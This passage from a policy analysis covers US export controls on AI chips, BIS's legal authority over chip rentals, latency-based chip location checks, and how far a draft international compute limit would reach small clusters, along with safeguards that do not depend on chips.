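Past enforcement has been slow. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia and that US authorities suspect of diverting some to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 that was still open in November 2026, though Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS can't easily punish a foreign data centre, but it can block its future chip purchases. That threat is serious only for an operator that wants more chips.

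The rule also leaves out chips inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal dispute is about whether renting out a chip counts as an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, and over their later transfer abroad. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays in Malaysia. BIS used to advise that such services were outside its rules, and Fedasiuk says the department's lawyers had reached the same conclusion in the 2000s.

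BIS now relies on its definition of a transfer within a foreign country, which includes a change in an item's end use. If a data centre starts using its chips for a Chinese customer above the limit, BIS treats that as a new transfer of the chips. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, which is older than the dispute, but it is harder to reconcile with BIS's request to Congress for new powers over remote access. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to provide those powers, but WilmerHale notes that it hasn't become law. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

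A lawsuit would be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. Companies may worry more about past rentals, because BIS argues that its 2023 rules already banned some of them and tells companies that broke those rules to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

### Checking where chips are

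IFP also wants chips to prove their location. In the method it favors, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the number being sent must come from within 200 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. IFP says advanced AI chips could do this without new hardware.

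Location checks would help against smuggling, but not much against rentals, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be. They would also do nothing about Chinese-made chips or the H20s and A100s already known to be in China. The owner of a smuggled chip can disconnect it from the internet. The check then shows only that the chip is missing, which is useful to investigators, but the chip can still run a downloaded model.

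No US export rule currently requires such checks. The AI Diffusion Rule made location verification a condition for one type of data-centre authorisation, but BIS removed that authorisation along with the rest of the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. Senators were still considering chip-tracking proposals in mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Times.

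Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional location software for its customers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, citing American calls for tracking, had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors. Mandatory location checks could give Beijing another reason to keep American chips out.

### Would an international limit reach small clusters?

An international agreement could cover chips in every country, including those made in China. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a detailed draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. It would also ban training runs that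 use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³.

Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,312. If inspectors converted other chips by TPP, an owner could keep the following without declaring them:

| Chip | Number within the limit | Combined memory | Room for Kimi K3's weights (1,400 GB)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | No |
| H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB | Yes |
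| Ascend 910C | 20 | 2,560 GB | Yes |
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB | Yes |
| H20 | 106 | 10,176 GB | Yes, seven times over |
| RTX 4090 | 47 | 1,128 GB | No |

The limit is loosest for the H20 because, like the US thresholds the H20 once passed, it doesn't count memory or bandwidth. An organisation with 106 H20s could serve R1 to about 1,500 people at once, at 21 tokens a second each. The cards would draw roughly 40 to 50 kilowatts, less than half of what one GB200 NVL72 cabinet uses, so inspectors would struggle to detect them from their electricity use. A limit that also counted memory or bandwidth would be much tighter.

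Fine-tuning would also continue. In the worked example, LoRA fine-tuning of V3 on 100 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one six-thousandth of the draft's limit for further training. Full fine-tuning of V3 needs about 112 H20s for memory alone, slightly more than the 106 allowed, but an owner could probably stay within the limit by moving part of the data to the servers' main memory.

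The draft does much better at its purpose of preventing new and more capable models. At 30 percent of their peak speed, sixteen H100s would take about eight months to perform 10²³ operations, nearly seven years to perform 10²⁴, and about 25 years to train another V3. People could try to link many small clusters over the internet, but they would have to keep a large group secret for a long time.

Privately held gaming cards are far below the limit. Wang and colleagues' machine serves R1 to one user with two RTX 5090s, which together have about 85 percent of one H100's TPP. To prevent such use, an agreement would have to cover single gaming cards and large servers in ordinary offices, and inspectors would have to find cards that people already own. A government could register new sales of the largest cards, but older ones would keep working for years.

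### Measures that don't depend on chips

Chip controls can't prevent small-scale use, so other measures have to deal with it. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, delay the release, or keep the weights private. It can also try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from a small model's training data, and the model resisted up to 300 million tokens of training meant to restore that knowledge. Training V3 on that many tokens would take about 17 hours on sixteen H20s, or three months on KVCache-AI's gaming-card server, so the protection would delay an individual far longer than an organisation. Governments could require hosting companies to check their customers, watch for abuse and act on reports, though this wouldn't affect people who run a model on their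 own machines. Defences against the misuse itself work whatever model or chip the attacker has. They include fixing software flaws quickly, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and confirming unusual payment requests through a second channel.
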